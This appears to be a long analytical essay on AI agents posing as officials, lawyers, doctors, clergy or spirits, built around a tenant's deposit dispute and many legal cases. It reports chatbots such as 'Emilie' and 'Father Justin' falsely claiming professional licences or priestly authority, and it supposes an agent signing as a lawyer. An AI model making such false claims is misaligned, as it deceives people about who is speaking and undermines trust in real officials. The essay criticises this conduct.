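Only 260 of the 32,424 government-impersonation complaints officially recorded in 2025 mentioned AI. Those complaints involved losses of $7.1 million, and they made up just under 1% of the total by both number and value. The true share must be higher, since a victim who mistook a synthetic voice for a human one would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly do not realise how far AI may be involved. But even if the true number were ten times as high, more than nine in ten government-impersonation complaints would still involve no AI.

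AI probably contributes to this fraud mainly by making it cheaper and easier to scale. The man who called Mount Washington spent over three hours on one restaurant and could not call another in the meantime. An AI system can hold many conversations at once, and the FBI says investment scammers already use AI to generate thousands of unique ones. Legitimate calling agents are also cheap; a Muse subscription costs $20.

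A perfect voice likeness matters less than the Rubio case might suggest. It helps an impostor who poses as someone the target has heard before, such as a cabinet secretary or a grandson. But the landlord doesn't know what anyone at the housing department sounds like, so any confident voice would do, and human impostors have always been able to supply one. His best defence is still to hang up and ring the department on its published number, which will expose an AI caller as easily as a human one.

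### What false notices do to real ones

These frauds also harm genuine officials, because people who have heard about fake notices start to doubt the real ones. A small calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen.

Suppose that a city's housing department sends landlords notices telling them to return a deposit of $1,800 or pay a penalty of $3,600 instead. Forgers send identical notices. Complying costs a landlord $1,800 whether or not his notice is real. Ignoring it costs him $3,600 if it is real and nothing if it is false. So he does better to comply if

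chance that the notice is real × $3,600 > $1,800,

which means whenever the chance is above one half.

| Real notices | False notices | Chance that a notice is real | Expected cost of ignoring it | What the landlord does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 1.00 | $3,600 | Complies |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | $3,240 | Complies |
| 90 | 90 | 0.50 | $1,800 | Either |
| 90 | 110 | 0.45 | $1,620 | Ignores it |

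When 110 of the 200 notices are false, landlords ignore all of them. The forgers get nothing, and the 90 tenants with genuine cases go without a total of $162,000, at least until the department enforces its penalties.

The calculation assumes that landlords care only about money, know roughly how many notices are false, risk nothing by ignoring a forgery, and all have the same threshold. Real landlords differ, so compliance would fall gradually. The department could respond by doubling the penalty to $7,200. The threshold would then drop to one quarter, and landlords would keep complying until there were 270 false notices. But landlords who honestly mistook a real notice for a fake would also pay the higher penalty.

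The most important assumption is that landlords can't check whether a notice is real. If calling the department takes $20 worth of a landlord's time, calling is his best choice with either 10 or 110 false notices, because he then pays only if the notice is real. Real notices would still work, but the department would have to answer a call about every notice. If 10 of 100 notices were false, 90 of the 100 calls would be about genuine ones.

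Impersonation scams have already made real officials harder to trust. Scammers also pose as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints about these scams. In its December notice, the FBI tells people not to assume that a message from a senior official is authentic. In its September notice, it says that authorities never demand payment by phone or text. This advice is sensible, but it means that an official with an honest reason to call about a payment should expect people to hang up.

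A tenant might object that one well-meant letter causes none of this damage. An eleventh false notice would lower the chance only from 0.90 to 0.89, and every landlord would still comply. If the landlord never found out the letter was false, his trust in the department wouldn't fall.

Both points are true, but the tenant can't rely on them. They don't know how many other people are sending false notices, and at around ninety, one more is enough to make landlords start ignoring real notices too. In the case with 110 forgeries, landlords ignore about 0.8 real notices for every false one, yet each of the 110 senders could have said that their own letter made no difference. The landlord may also well find out that the tenant's notice is false, since he only has to call the department, as the FBI tells everyone to do. He will then know that such notices can be fake, and the tenant's good intentions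 won't make him any more likely to believe the next real one.

The objection is weaker still when an AI agent writes the letter. A tenant who forges a letterhead decides about one landlord, but a widely used model gets the same request from many tenants, most of whom will say they are owed the money. If its developer lets it pose as the housing department for one sincere tenant, it will do so for all of them, and in the example 91 would be enough.

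## Posing as a lawyer or a doctor

A landlord takes a lawyer's letter seriously because he assumes the lawyer knows how a court case would go. American debt collectors noticed long ago that lawyers' letters work on debtors too, and Congress and the courts have been dealing with the results for decades.

### Letters on a lawyer's letterhead

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 forbids debt collectors to use any "false, deceptive, or misleading representation" to collect a debt. The examples listed in 15 U.S.C. § 1692e include several poses the deposit agent could adopt. A collector may not falsely state or imply that a letter comes from an attorney, or that the federal government or a state vouches for the collector. Collectors also may not send papers that look like a court's or threaten a lawsuit that nobody intends to bring.

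The Act would not normally apply to the tenant. It covers people who regularly collect debts for others, and only debts that consumers owe. The landlord owes the deposit as part of his business. But judges applying the Act have had to decide what recipients understand from a lawyer's name on a letter.

In 1991 a collection agency sent Christ Clomon six form letters about $9.42 that she allegedly owed to a company selling magazine subscriptions. The agency wrote to about a million debtors a year for that company. Its computer filled in each name, address and balance, and no employee looked at a debtor's file until the debtor replied. Clomon's first letter carried the name of an account supervisor. The other five had the letterhead of P.D. Jackson, attorney at law, and a printed copy of his signature.

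Jackson really was a lawyer and the agency's general counsel, working part-time for about $24,000 a year. If he had spent one minute on each debtor, a year's letters would have taken him more than eight years of full-time work. He had approved the wording and the mailing procedure, but he never looked at Clomon's file or the letters sent to her. Yet one of those letters said he had told the agency that it could "lawfully undertake collection activity to collect your debt".

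The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against Jackson in *Christ Clomon, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Philip D. Jackson, Defendant-appellant* (Cabranes, 1993), although it accepted that the letterhead was accurate "at least in a literal sense." The court held that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer controlled or supervised the sending of the letter and had formed an opinion about the particular debtor's case. Jackson had done neither. Clomon claimed no loss, but she received $1,000, the most the Act allowed, plus her legal fees.

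Jackson argued that mass mailing is economically necessary when the debts are so small. The court agreed that it may sometimes be the only feasible method, but held that this doesn't excuse deception. A company whose agents pursue $1,800 deposits could make the same argument about cost, but should expect a court to reject it too.

The court also judged the letter by how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand it. This standard protects gullible people as well as shrewd ones, but it doesn't protect bizarre misreadings. For example, another court had held that even a naive debtor knows that a "Revenue Department" may belong to a department store. An agent that applied the belief test this way would ask whether a trusting landlord could reasonably take the letter for a lawyer's, even if an experienced landlord wouldn't be fooled.

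### Attorney letters in bulk

Suppose a company offers tenants an AI agent and pays a real lawyer for permission to sign the agent's letters with her name. Unlike the collection agency's computer, the agent can read each lease, compare the photographs and look up the state's rules, and its analysis might be better than a hurried lawyer's. Under *Clomon*, though, the signature implies that the lawyer has formed her own opinion. The agent's work can help her form that opinion but can't replace it.

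It is less clear how much work the lawyer has to do. Orrick (2023), a law firm, describes a later Second Circuit decision in which a debtor complained that non-lawyers or automated systems had performed several of the steps behind a letter, and that the work could have taken very little time. The court ruled against the debtor because the attorney had stated that he analysed the account and formed an opinion about it. A New York law firm, however, lost its case. According to the ABA Journal's *Law Firm Loses Debt Collection Case; Plaintiff's Attorney to Seek 6-Figure Fee*, a federal judge called the firm's review "superficial" and found that it had made little or no effort to verify the information it had received about the debtor.

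So automation is acceptable as long as the lawyer forms her own opinion of each letter before approving it. If she spent thirty seconds on each file, she could approve 960 letters in an eight-hour day. Thirty seconds might be enough for a simple case if the agent has laid out the evidence well. How often she refuses would be a useful sign of whether she is judging the letters herself. If she has approved every one for a month, it is hard to believe that she is.

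An agent that signs as "attorney for the tenant" when there is no attorney is in a worse position than Jackson, whose letterhead was at least literally true.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one time for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters tailored to the customer's case. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page letter. The letter contained the phrase, a demand for money, and a warning that failing to settle could lead to a costly judgment. The complaint also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check them. A flattering quotation that its website attributed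 to the *Los Angeles Times* came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, the order also bars it from claiming, without competent and reliable evidence, that its service operates like a human lawyer or does any other professional's work as that professional would. Some commenters asked for further measures, including mandatory disclaimers and audits, but the FTC declined, replying that the core deception was "overstating the legal capabilities" of the service.

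The FTC's case against DoNotPay protects the company's customers. The order covers what DoNotPay says when it advertises or sells its products. None of the charges concerned the people who received the demand letters, and the FTC did not allege that those letters claimed to come from a lawyer.

A company can deceive its customer without deceiving the other side, and vice versa. One company might truthfully advertise that its agent will sign as a lawyer whenever a user asks. A tenant who uses it gets what they paid for, and only the landlord is misled. Another company might sell a "robot lawyer" that is bad at legal work but sends its letters in the tenant's own name. The tenant has then wasted their money, while the landlord has received a weak but honest letter. An order like DoNotPay's would stop the second company's advertising but not the first company's letters.

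Other rules could apply to those letters. States restrict who may practise law, and the State Bar of California sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice on that ground in June 2023. If the agent wrote in the name of a real law firm, the FTC's impersonation rule might also apply, since it covers impersonation of businesses as well as governments.

### Doctors, nurses and "Emilie"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, builds on older laws that forbid unlicensed people to use titles implying a health-care licence. Licensing boards can now enforce those bans against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its "advertising or functionality", which covers the system's conversations as well as its marketing. AB 489 also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a prohibited title or phrase is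 a separate violation.

Because AB 489 covers "functionality", a company can break the law through what its chatbot tells people, even if its advertising complies. The text doesn't require the person misled to be a patient. If the deposit agent emailed the landlord an assessment from "the tenant's physician" blaming mould in the flat for the tenant's asthma, that would seem to fall within the wording, although the legislature was mainly worried about patients and a medical board might have more urgent cases. AB 489 does not cover posing as a lawyer.

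The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) quotes the bill's author as saying that people who use a "nurse advice" line should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is on the other end. The committee knew of no opposition, and the bill had passed the Assembly 79 to 0. The California Medical Association, one of the bill's sponsors, represents doctors, who have an obvious interest in keeping the title to themselves, but privacy groups and retired teachers also supported the bill.

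The committee's analysis also describes an earlier California rule that resembles *Clomon*. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must tell them so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under an older law against unlicensed medical practice. The company's Character.AI service lets people create and talk to AI characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes an investigator's conversation with "Emilie", a character whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication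 might help, she answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

Comparing Emilie to the stage Elvis fails when somebody asks her in earnest whether she is a doctor. A defender of the service could still make the comparison, because users pick her from a list of characters, her profile invites them to play the patient, and many of those 45,500 interactions may have been pure play. But if a worried member of the audience asked an actor in a hospital drama whether he could really treat her, he would say no, and he certainly wouldn't recite a licence number. Asking about a state licence is one of the few ways a user can step out of the story, and Emilie answered in character.

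The investigator was presumably not fooled, but Pennsylvania doesn't need to show that anyone was. Its Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured a particular person. The Shapiro Administration, which announced the suit, argues that presenting oneself as licensed is already unlawful.

Other services have the same problem. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports on a test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. Where a site had no suitable character, the reporter created a doctor by entering a description. The test therefore shows little about how often ordinary users meet fake doctors. It is more relevant to an agent whose user has asked it to pose as a doctor. Such an agent may well invent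 credentials if the landlord asks for them.

No court appears to have ruled on Pennsylvania's claim as of early December 2026. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general have called for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They are mainly concerned about safety and the private conversations the company stores, some of which are with characters that present themselves as therapists and doctors.

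Labeling a chatbot as software would answer a complaint about a false title, but some laws and lawsuits target the advice itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. If a state forbids chatbots to provide therapy at all, a chatbot that does so breaks the law even if it admits to being software. A lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles.

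### What an expert says and who is saying it

*Expert content* is what an expert would say, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit and which section of the law sets the deadline. *Expert status* is the speaker's claim to be qualified. An AI agent can provide expert content without claiming expert status. Tenants have always been able to look up the law in a library and quote it to their landlords, and whether a quotation is correct doesn't depend on whether a person or software found it.

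Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, drew a similar line in the DoNotPay case in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He voted for the complaint because the company had deceived its customers, but declined to support the State Bar's claim that it was practising law without authorisation. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

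Ferguson's view is open to dispute, because bad advice can ruin somebody even when it is honestly labeled. That is one reason a state might ban AI therapy outright. But that dispute is about what help a user may get from a machine, and neither side needs to defend putting a false signature on a letter to somebody else.

The content of a message can sometimes imply a professional status that the writer hasn't claimed. A letter full of "pursuant to" and "without prejudice" sounds as if a lawyer wrote it, even with no title at the bottom. An agent can reduce this risk by using plain language and saying who the writer is.

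### Can a true statement do harm under a false title?

A tenant might object that the false title is harmless if the rest of the letter is correct. The letter states the law accurately, so "attorney for the tenant" only leads the landlord to believe something true and pay the $1,800 he should already have paid. Under the law of fraud, the landlord would probably struggle to show that he had lost anything.

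Neither the agent nor the tenant can be sure that the letter is correct. The tenant may have misremembered the lease or not told the agent about the damage to the kitchen, and the lawyer's title makes the landlord less likely to find the mistake.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that agents send 1,000 such letters, and that in 100 of them the landlord was in fact entitled to keep the money. Half of all landlords would check a letter from a tenant's AI assistant, but only one in ten would check a letter from a lawyer. Those who check find any mistake, and those who don't check simply pay. With honest letters, 50 landlords pay money they don't owe. With lawyers' letters, 90 do. The other 40 landlords lose $72,000 between them because of the title. Meanwhile the 900 tenants who were in the right gain little from it, since a landlord who checks a correct letter learns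 that he should pay. (In reality, some would stall anyway, and a frightening signature might hurry them along.)

Blaming the 40 for not checking would be unfair. *Clomon* quotes a 1937 Supreme Court decision holding that there is "no duty resting upon a citizen to suspect the honesty" of the people he does business with. Professional titles are useful because they save people from investigating everything themselves.

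By using the title, the agent also misleads the landlord about the tenant. A tenant who pays a lawyer in a dispute over $1,800 is probably serious about going to court. The landlord may pay for that reason alone, or spend a few hundred dollars on his own lawyer, without thinking much about the letter's account of the law.

The title also carries duties. A real lawyer owes her client competence and confidentiality, and she can lose her licence for lying to the other side. The landlord trusts her partly because she has a career to lose. An invented lawyer has accepted none of these duties. If the letter is wrong, the landlord has nobody to report to the bar, and the tenant has nobody to blame for bad advice. An invented doctor has accepted no duties either, and the patient can't call her if the treatment goes wrong.

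Real lawyers send careless letters too, as the New York firm's case shows. But a court could hold that firm responsible because it existed.

### Rewriting the deposit letter

The letter signed "attorney for the tenant" fails both of the tests for harmless false claims. A landlord has no particular reason to doubt that a tenant has hired a lawyer, and believing it could easily change his mind about paying. The agent could still cite the law without claiming to be a lawyer, as in the example letter below. The names and the statute in it are invented, and a real agent would have to look up the relevant state's rules because they differ between states.

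> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> I am an AI assistant writing for your former tenant, Alex Moreno, who has read and approved this letter. I am not a lawyer, and no lawyer has reviewed it.
>
> Alex moved out of 14 Mill Street on September 30 and gave you a forwarding address that day. You hold a deposit of $1,800. Alex has received neither the money nor a list of deductions.
>
> Section 12 of the state's Security Deposit Act gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or explain in writing why he is keeping it. That period ended on October 30. If a landlord misses the deadline, section 14 allows the tenant to claim up to twice the deposit. I attach both sections, the lease and the photographs Alex took when moving out.
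>
> Please pay the $1,800 by December 18. If you believe you may keep some of it, please send Alex an itemised list with receipts by then. Otherwise, Alex intends to file a claim in small claims court on December 21.
>
> If you think any of this is wrong, please tell us why. You can check the law with a lawyer or the city's housing office, and reach Alex directly at the number below.

The letter's legal pressure comes from the deadline, the evidence and the prospect of paying $3,600, none of which depends on the writer's profession. The landlord can check all of this, and if Alex is right, checking will make the letter more convincing. If the landlord has receipts for a new kitchen, he can send them in reply.

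The threat to sue also has to be true. Section 1692e forbids debt collectors from threatening action they don't intend to take, and the same standard makes sense for an agent. Before writing the threat, the agent should ask whether Alex intends to file in small claims court, and leave it out if the answer is no. A landlord would reasonably believe a stated filing date, even though some bluffing is normal in bargaining.

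The law may not require the agent to say that it is an AI. California's 2018 law on bots, for instance, covers deception meant to bring about a sale or influence a vote, and asking for a deposit back is probably neither. But without the disclosure, the landlord might well assume that a person wrote the letter, perhaps one with legal training. The letter also says that no lawyer has reviewed it, because the trusting reader whom *Clomon* protects might otherwise think that an AI assistant that quotes statutes belongs to a law firm.

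Some landlords who would have paid after getting a lawyer's letter will ignore this one, which hurts tenants who are in the right but can't afford a lawyer. Alex can still file the claim, as the letter said. If a lawyer or legal aid office takes the case, the agent can draft the next letter for the lawyer to review, and the words "attorney for the tenant" will be true.

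## Posing as a priest, a psychic or a spirit

A court can check whether somebody is a lawyer or a police officer, but not whether a message came from God or the landlord's late mother. American judges won't try, because the First Amendment keeps the government from deciding which religious claims are true. Courts have therefore had to find ways to stop religious and psychic frauds without ruling on religion, and some of those ways also work for an AI agent.

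### The Ballards and their saint

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944) concerned the family behind the "I Am" movement, whom prosecutors had charged with mail fraud. The indictment listed 18 claims that prosecutors said were false and that the family knew were false. For example, the Ballards said that a divine being called Saint Germain sent messages to mankind through Guy Ballard, who died before the indictment, and that the family had cured hundreds of people by supernatural power.

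The trial judge told jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed what they taught, and to acquit them if they did. Jurors were not to consider whether Jesus had really dictated any of the movement's writings. They convicted the defendants, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because it held that prosecutors also had to prove that at least some of the claims were false.

The Supreme Court disagreed. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority. If a jury could try the Ballards' visions, it could also try the miracles of the New Testament, and a hostile jury could send believers to jail. The trial judge had therefore been right not to let the jury decide whether the claims were true. The Ballards argued that the jury shouldn't have judged their sincerity either, but the majority didn't settle that point and sent their remaining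 arguments back to the appeals court.

The dissenters disagreed about sincerity. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, joined by two colleagues, would have restored the convictions, because a person can lie about his state of mind as he can about any other fact. Stone also thought that some religious stories contain ordinary factual claims. If a man claims to have shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a certain day, prosecutors should be able to show that he has never been there.

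Justice Robert Jackson saw "nothing but humbug" in the Ballards' teachings but would have dropped the case. The usual way to prove that somebody lied about an event is to show that it never happened, and the court had ruled out that kind of proof. Jurors would have to decide whether anyone could believe such a thing, and those who found it absurd would tend to say no. Jackson added that people take doctrines more or less literally, and that some use religious symbols with the reservations of a parent talking about Santa Claus. But he would have allowed the prosecution of a leader who collected money for a church building and spent it on himself.

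Jackson's objection is convincing when the only evidence against a believer is that the belief is strange, but much less convincing when there is other evidence, such as a private letter in which the prophet laughs at his followers. Stone and Jackson wanted opposite results, but both would have let a court examine the ordinary facts around a religious claim, like where a man was or what he did with the money.

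### Who would have to be sincere?

If a tenant tells an agent to write to the landlord as the landlord's dead mother, it isn't obvious whether a jury should examine the tenant's belief or the agent's. Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Even if they do, there is little reason to think this agent believes it is the landlord's mother, because it would have written as his grandfather just as readily.

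The remaining question is whether the people involved are sincere. A tenant who asked for the message as a trick knows that the mother didn't send it, and using software to deliver it doesn't make the tenant sincere.

A tenant who believes in the message is harder to judge. Some people think spirits speak through Ouija boards, and somebody could think the same of a chatbot. Suppose the tenant asked the agent to let the mother speak and honestly believes that she did. Under the trial judge's instruction in *Ballard*, a jury that accepted the belief as honest would have to acquit the tenant of lying about the spirit.

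However, an email that begins "This is your mother" would still hide how it was produced. The tenant could write instead, "I asked an AI system to let your mother speak through it, and I believe that this is from her." The landlord might be appalled, but he would know what had happened and could decide what to make of it. So a sincere believer can pass on the message honestly and has no excuse for concealing the software.

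### The Maria Duval letters

The best-documented fraud of this kind was partly automated long before language models. *United States v. Runner* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, describes how Patrice Runner ran a mail-order business from Montreal for about twenty years under the names of psychics, most often Maria Duval. Duval, a real woman in France with a reputation as a psychic, had licensed her name and likeness to the business but had no part in its letters. Runner wrote many of them himself, and copywriters wrote others.

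Runner rented lists of people who had bought from other mail-order firms, and tended to choose those over 55 with lower incomes. The first letter, which came with a questionnaire, told them that Duval had had a vision about them and that money might be on its way. Anyone who filled in the questionnaire got a "psychic reading" of 16 to 18 pages, assembled by computer from stock passages and their answers, along with a request for $40 for a fuller one. Offers of charms and ceremonies at around $45 each followed for as long as the customer kept replying.

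The business offered a "Vibratory Crystal" that it said was five million years old and from a remote village in Paraguay. The crystal came from a bulk-goods store called PartyMart, as did a gold and sapphire ring that had cost the business $2.81. Customers could also pay $45 for a psychic to perform seven ceremonies for their seven dearest wishes. They wrote the wishes on the parchment provided and posted it back, but nobody performed the ceremonies.

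According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme*, the scheme had more than 1.3 million victims in the United States. They lost an average of about $135 each, or three purchases, although some people lost thousands. The appeals court puts the takings at more than $150 million. Four of Runner's associates pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted Runner on 14 of 18 counts, and he got ten years in prison.

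On appeal, Runner argued that nobody could have been cheated, because everybody knows magic isn't real. A stage Elvis could offer much the same defence. Runner also argued that his customers got the hope and mystery they were paying for. Many of them had bought from him again.

Runner had lied about who wrote the letters and what customers would receive. Lies like these are common in fraud cases, and a jury could find that he had tricked people into paying, so the court didn't need to decide whether magic is real. The belief test gives the same answer when applied to the right belief. A customer may have doubted the claims about vibrations but still been quite sure that a woman named Maria Duval had read her questionnaire.

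Duval had licensed her name to Runner, but that didn't help Runner either, because the customers hadn't agreed to be misled about who was writing to them. The lawyer P.D. Jackson had also agreed to let collection letters go out with his printed signature.

The ruling also weakens the tenant's argument that the landlord lost nothing because he owed the money anyway. *Runner* relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had held earlier in 2025 that prosecutors in federal mail and wire fraud cases need not prove that the victim ended up poorer, only that someone used a material lie to get him to hand over money or property in a transaction. A court might treat repaying a genuine debt differently, and few prosecutors would take up a case over $1,800. Still, the tenant would be unwise to rely on this argument in a criminal court.

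### "Leon" the Obeahman

In *R. v. Welsh (J.)*, a 2013 Ontario Court of Appeal case, a police officer posed as a spiritual practitioner while investigating a murder. Several gunmen had shot Youhan Oraha dead in a parking lot, and the police suspected Evol Robinson, Jahmar Welsh and Ruben Pinnock, among others. They learned that Robinson's and Welsh's mother, Colette Robinson, believed in spirits. The undercover officer then befriended her as "Leon", a practitioner of Obeah, a set of Caribbean spiritual beliefs and practices with roots in West Africa.

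Slaw's *Consistency in Case-by-Case Privilege for Religious Communications* (2018) quotes the court's account of what Leon did. He told her that Oraha's spirit wanted revenge on her family. To demonstrate his powers, he left a dead crow on her doorstep and had another officer pretend to fall ill while stopping her car. He said he could protect the family from the spirit and from the police, but only if he knew exactly how Oraha had died. Robinson and Pinnock told him enough to help convict them.

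The trial judge accepted that Obeah is a religion and that one of the two men sincerely believed in it. He admitted the statements anyway, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Leon had encouraged the men's beliefs and hadn't stopped them from worshipping. More importantly, they had gone to him for help escaping prosecution, which the court did not regard as a spiritual need. For the same reason, the statements didn't get the legal protection that a confession to a priest might.

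The men also argued that the operation was a "dirty trick" that should shock the community. The standard Canadian example of such a trick is a policeman who poses as a prison chaplain and hears a suspect's confession. The court thought Leon's case was different, again because of what the men wanted from him and because they weren't in custody. It warned that the ruling gave police no "carte blanche" to exploit suspects' beliefs, and that sincere people who sought religious counsel from a false adviser might well win. The Supreme Court of Canada (2013) declined to hear a further appeal.

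*Faith and Acts* (2013), a post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, calls the decision sensible because the men were using their faith to shield themselves from the consequences of a killing. Kamari Clarke, an anthropologist who wrote in HuffPost Canada before the ruling, thought that police should never pose as religious figures. Clarke argued that if a believer's rights are intact as long as he *thinks* he is talking to a priest, the state can put its officers into any religious relationship, and people will stop trusting their clergy.

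Slaw objects to the distinction between religious help and help against the police. Slave societies persecuted Obeah, so its followers have long sought protection from a hostile legal system, among other things. On this view, the court took Christian confession as its model and found that Obeah didn't fit. But the court's distinction has some merit, since a Catholic who asks his priest to hide the gun isn't confessing either.

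Slaw's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. By its account, the police were willing to pose as an Obeahman because they didn't consider Obeah a real religion, and Canadian police had never posed as clergy before. The court said the officers' opinions didn't matter because the trial judge had rejected them. That may justify admitting the evidence, but it doesn't show that the police would also have posed as a rabbi.

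Leon was trying to solve a murder, and his methods had to survive review by two courts. The deposit agent has no public duty, and no judge reviews its work. Its target is also more like the prisoner who confesses to a false chaplain, because a landlord who takes his priest's letter to heart is looking for moral guidance, not trying to avoid punishment for a murder.

### Influence without a lie

Judges in England and Australia can sometimes undo a religious gift even when everyone was honest. *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (Ridge, 2003) describes the leading English case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined the Sisters of the Poor, a sisterhood that did charitable work in London. She took a vow of poverty and gave all her property to its head, Miss Skinner. The rules required the sisters to treat their superior's voice as the voice of God and barred Miss Allcard from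 seeking outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. Years later she left, became a Roman Catholic and sued to recover her gifts.

The judges were sure that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard. Miss Skinner had kept nothing for herself, and most of the money had gone to charity. Yet Miss Allcard lost only because she had waited too long to sue. Lord Justice Lindley wrote that "of all influences religious influence is the most dangerous and the most powerful," and he thought its use was often impossible to prove.

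The courts therefore presume undue influence when one party has a strong enough hold over the other and the gift is one that the relationship wouldn't normally explain. The recipient then has to show that the giver made a free and informed choice, usually by proving that the giver had independent advice. The first judge to hear Miss Allcard's case thought she would have dismissed such advice as a temptation of the devil, but the lack of it still counted against Miss Skinner.

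This approach avoids the problem in *Ballard*, because the court doesn't have to decide whether a claim is true or whether anyone believes it. Ridge describes an Australian case in which a dying woman gave most of her assets to her Baptist pastor because she believed God had asked her to. On a generous reading, the pastor honestly shared her belief, but the court set the gifts aside anyway. *Spiritualist Sued*, a 1934 newspaper report in Papers Past, describes a similar case in which a spiritualist named Beddow took money from a widow who thought she was carrying out her dead husband's wishes. The judge accepted that Beddow might believe in spiritualism, and still gave the widow judgment for £900.

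The doctrine can override what a believer really wanted. The dying woman never changed her mind, and her children sued only after her death. In another Australian case, a mother gave her only large asset, a farm, to the Hare Krishna movement. The judge studied the movement's scriptures and found that they didn't require a woman with young children to give away her property. He wasn't deciding whether the scriptures were true, but an American judge might have been nervous about interpreting them at all.

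It would be hard to apply the presumption to the deposit. A landlord who returns $1,800 that he owes is not making a surprising gift, and he has no long relationship with whoever wrote to him, so he would have to prove that somebody actually used improper influence. The presumption seems more relevant when a lonely person consults a chatbot every night for spiritual guidance and it suggests a donation to the company that runs it. Even if she knew all along that it was software, that isn't enough to rebut the presumption by the reasoning in *Allcard*, and the company would be wise to make sure she talks to somebody else before she pays.

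### Father Justin and the copied pastor

On April 23, 2024, Catholic Answers, an American non-profit that explains and defends Catholicism, launched "Father Justin", an animated AI character with a beard and clerical dress who answered spoken questions about the faith. Christian (2024) reports in *AI 'priest' sparks more backlash than belief* that the organisation's IT director was confident nobody would mistake the character for a human.

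He may well have been right, but users found that Father Justin also claimed to be a real priest. A professor posted that it had said it was ordained and could hear her confession, absolve her and officiate at her wedding. A reporter asked whether it could forgive sins, and it replied that, as a Catholic priest, it had the authority. When she asked it to hear a confession there and then, it declined and referred her to a local church. Within about a day, Catholic Answers had removed its title and collar and renamed it "Justin".

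A user could know that Father Justin was a computer program and still wonder whether his absolution counted. So disclosing that a speaker is an AI addresses the belief that it is human, but not necessarily the belief that it has sacred powers. In *Just "Justin" for Now* (Check, 2024), the president of Catholic Answers admits that the organisation hadn't foreseen anyone seeking absolution "from a computer graphic". Church Times' *Avatar priest 'unfrocked' after online blunders* (2024) reports that this was after six months of testing.

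Check explains that the priest was meant to convey "knowledge and authority". A column in a Catholic newspaper, The Record's *Why the AI 'priest' — 'Fr. Justin' — failed*, replies that a priest's authority doesn't come from what he knows. Priests differ from lawyers in this respect. An agent can quote the law of deposits correctly without being a lawyer, and a lay character can explain what the Church teaches about confession. But in Catholic teaching, absolution depends on the priest's ordination, so a chatbot can't give it, whatever words it uses.

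The objection in this episode was to the character's claim to be a priest. None of the Catholics involved wanted to keep AI out of religion altogether. Father Thomas Dailey, who teaches at a seminary in Pennsylvania, told Christian that language models can provide a lot of information as long as people check it against official teaching. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* covers a forum in Rome on how AI could serve the Church, and shows a picture of MagisteriumAI, a system that answers questions about doctrine. Catholic Answers kept its app.

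Father Justin was an invented character, but scammers in 2025 and 2026 also used AI to imitate the voices and faces of real clergy and ask their followers for money. The imitations are more persuasive because a congregation knows how its pastor sounds, and they are easy to make because many churches put their sermons online. Pastors also often raise funds, so a request for money doesn't seem unusual. Since the lie is about who is asking, a court could treat it like Runner's letters without ruling on religious questions.

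### Santa, saints and rituals

Suppose a father asks an AI agent to phone his six-year-old daughter, posing as Santa Claus. She believes what it tells her and goes to bed early for a week. The call meets the belief test and the decision test, just as the fake health inspector does, yet hardly anyone would think it wrong.

The Santa call is acceptable because the girl's father, who is responsible for her, has agreed to it on her behalf. He knows what Santa will say and can end the call. The pretence is for her pleasure, and she will learn the truth in a few years. The landlord has nobody protecting him in this way, since the only person who agreed to the message from his mother is the one who wants his money.

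A guardian's consent has limits too. The father hasn't agreed to a Santa who recommends the toys of a company that paid for the call. And he shouldn't agree to one who promises his daughter that her sick brother will recover if she is good, because she might blame herself if he doesn't.

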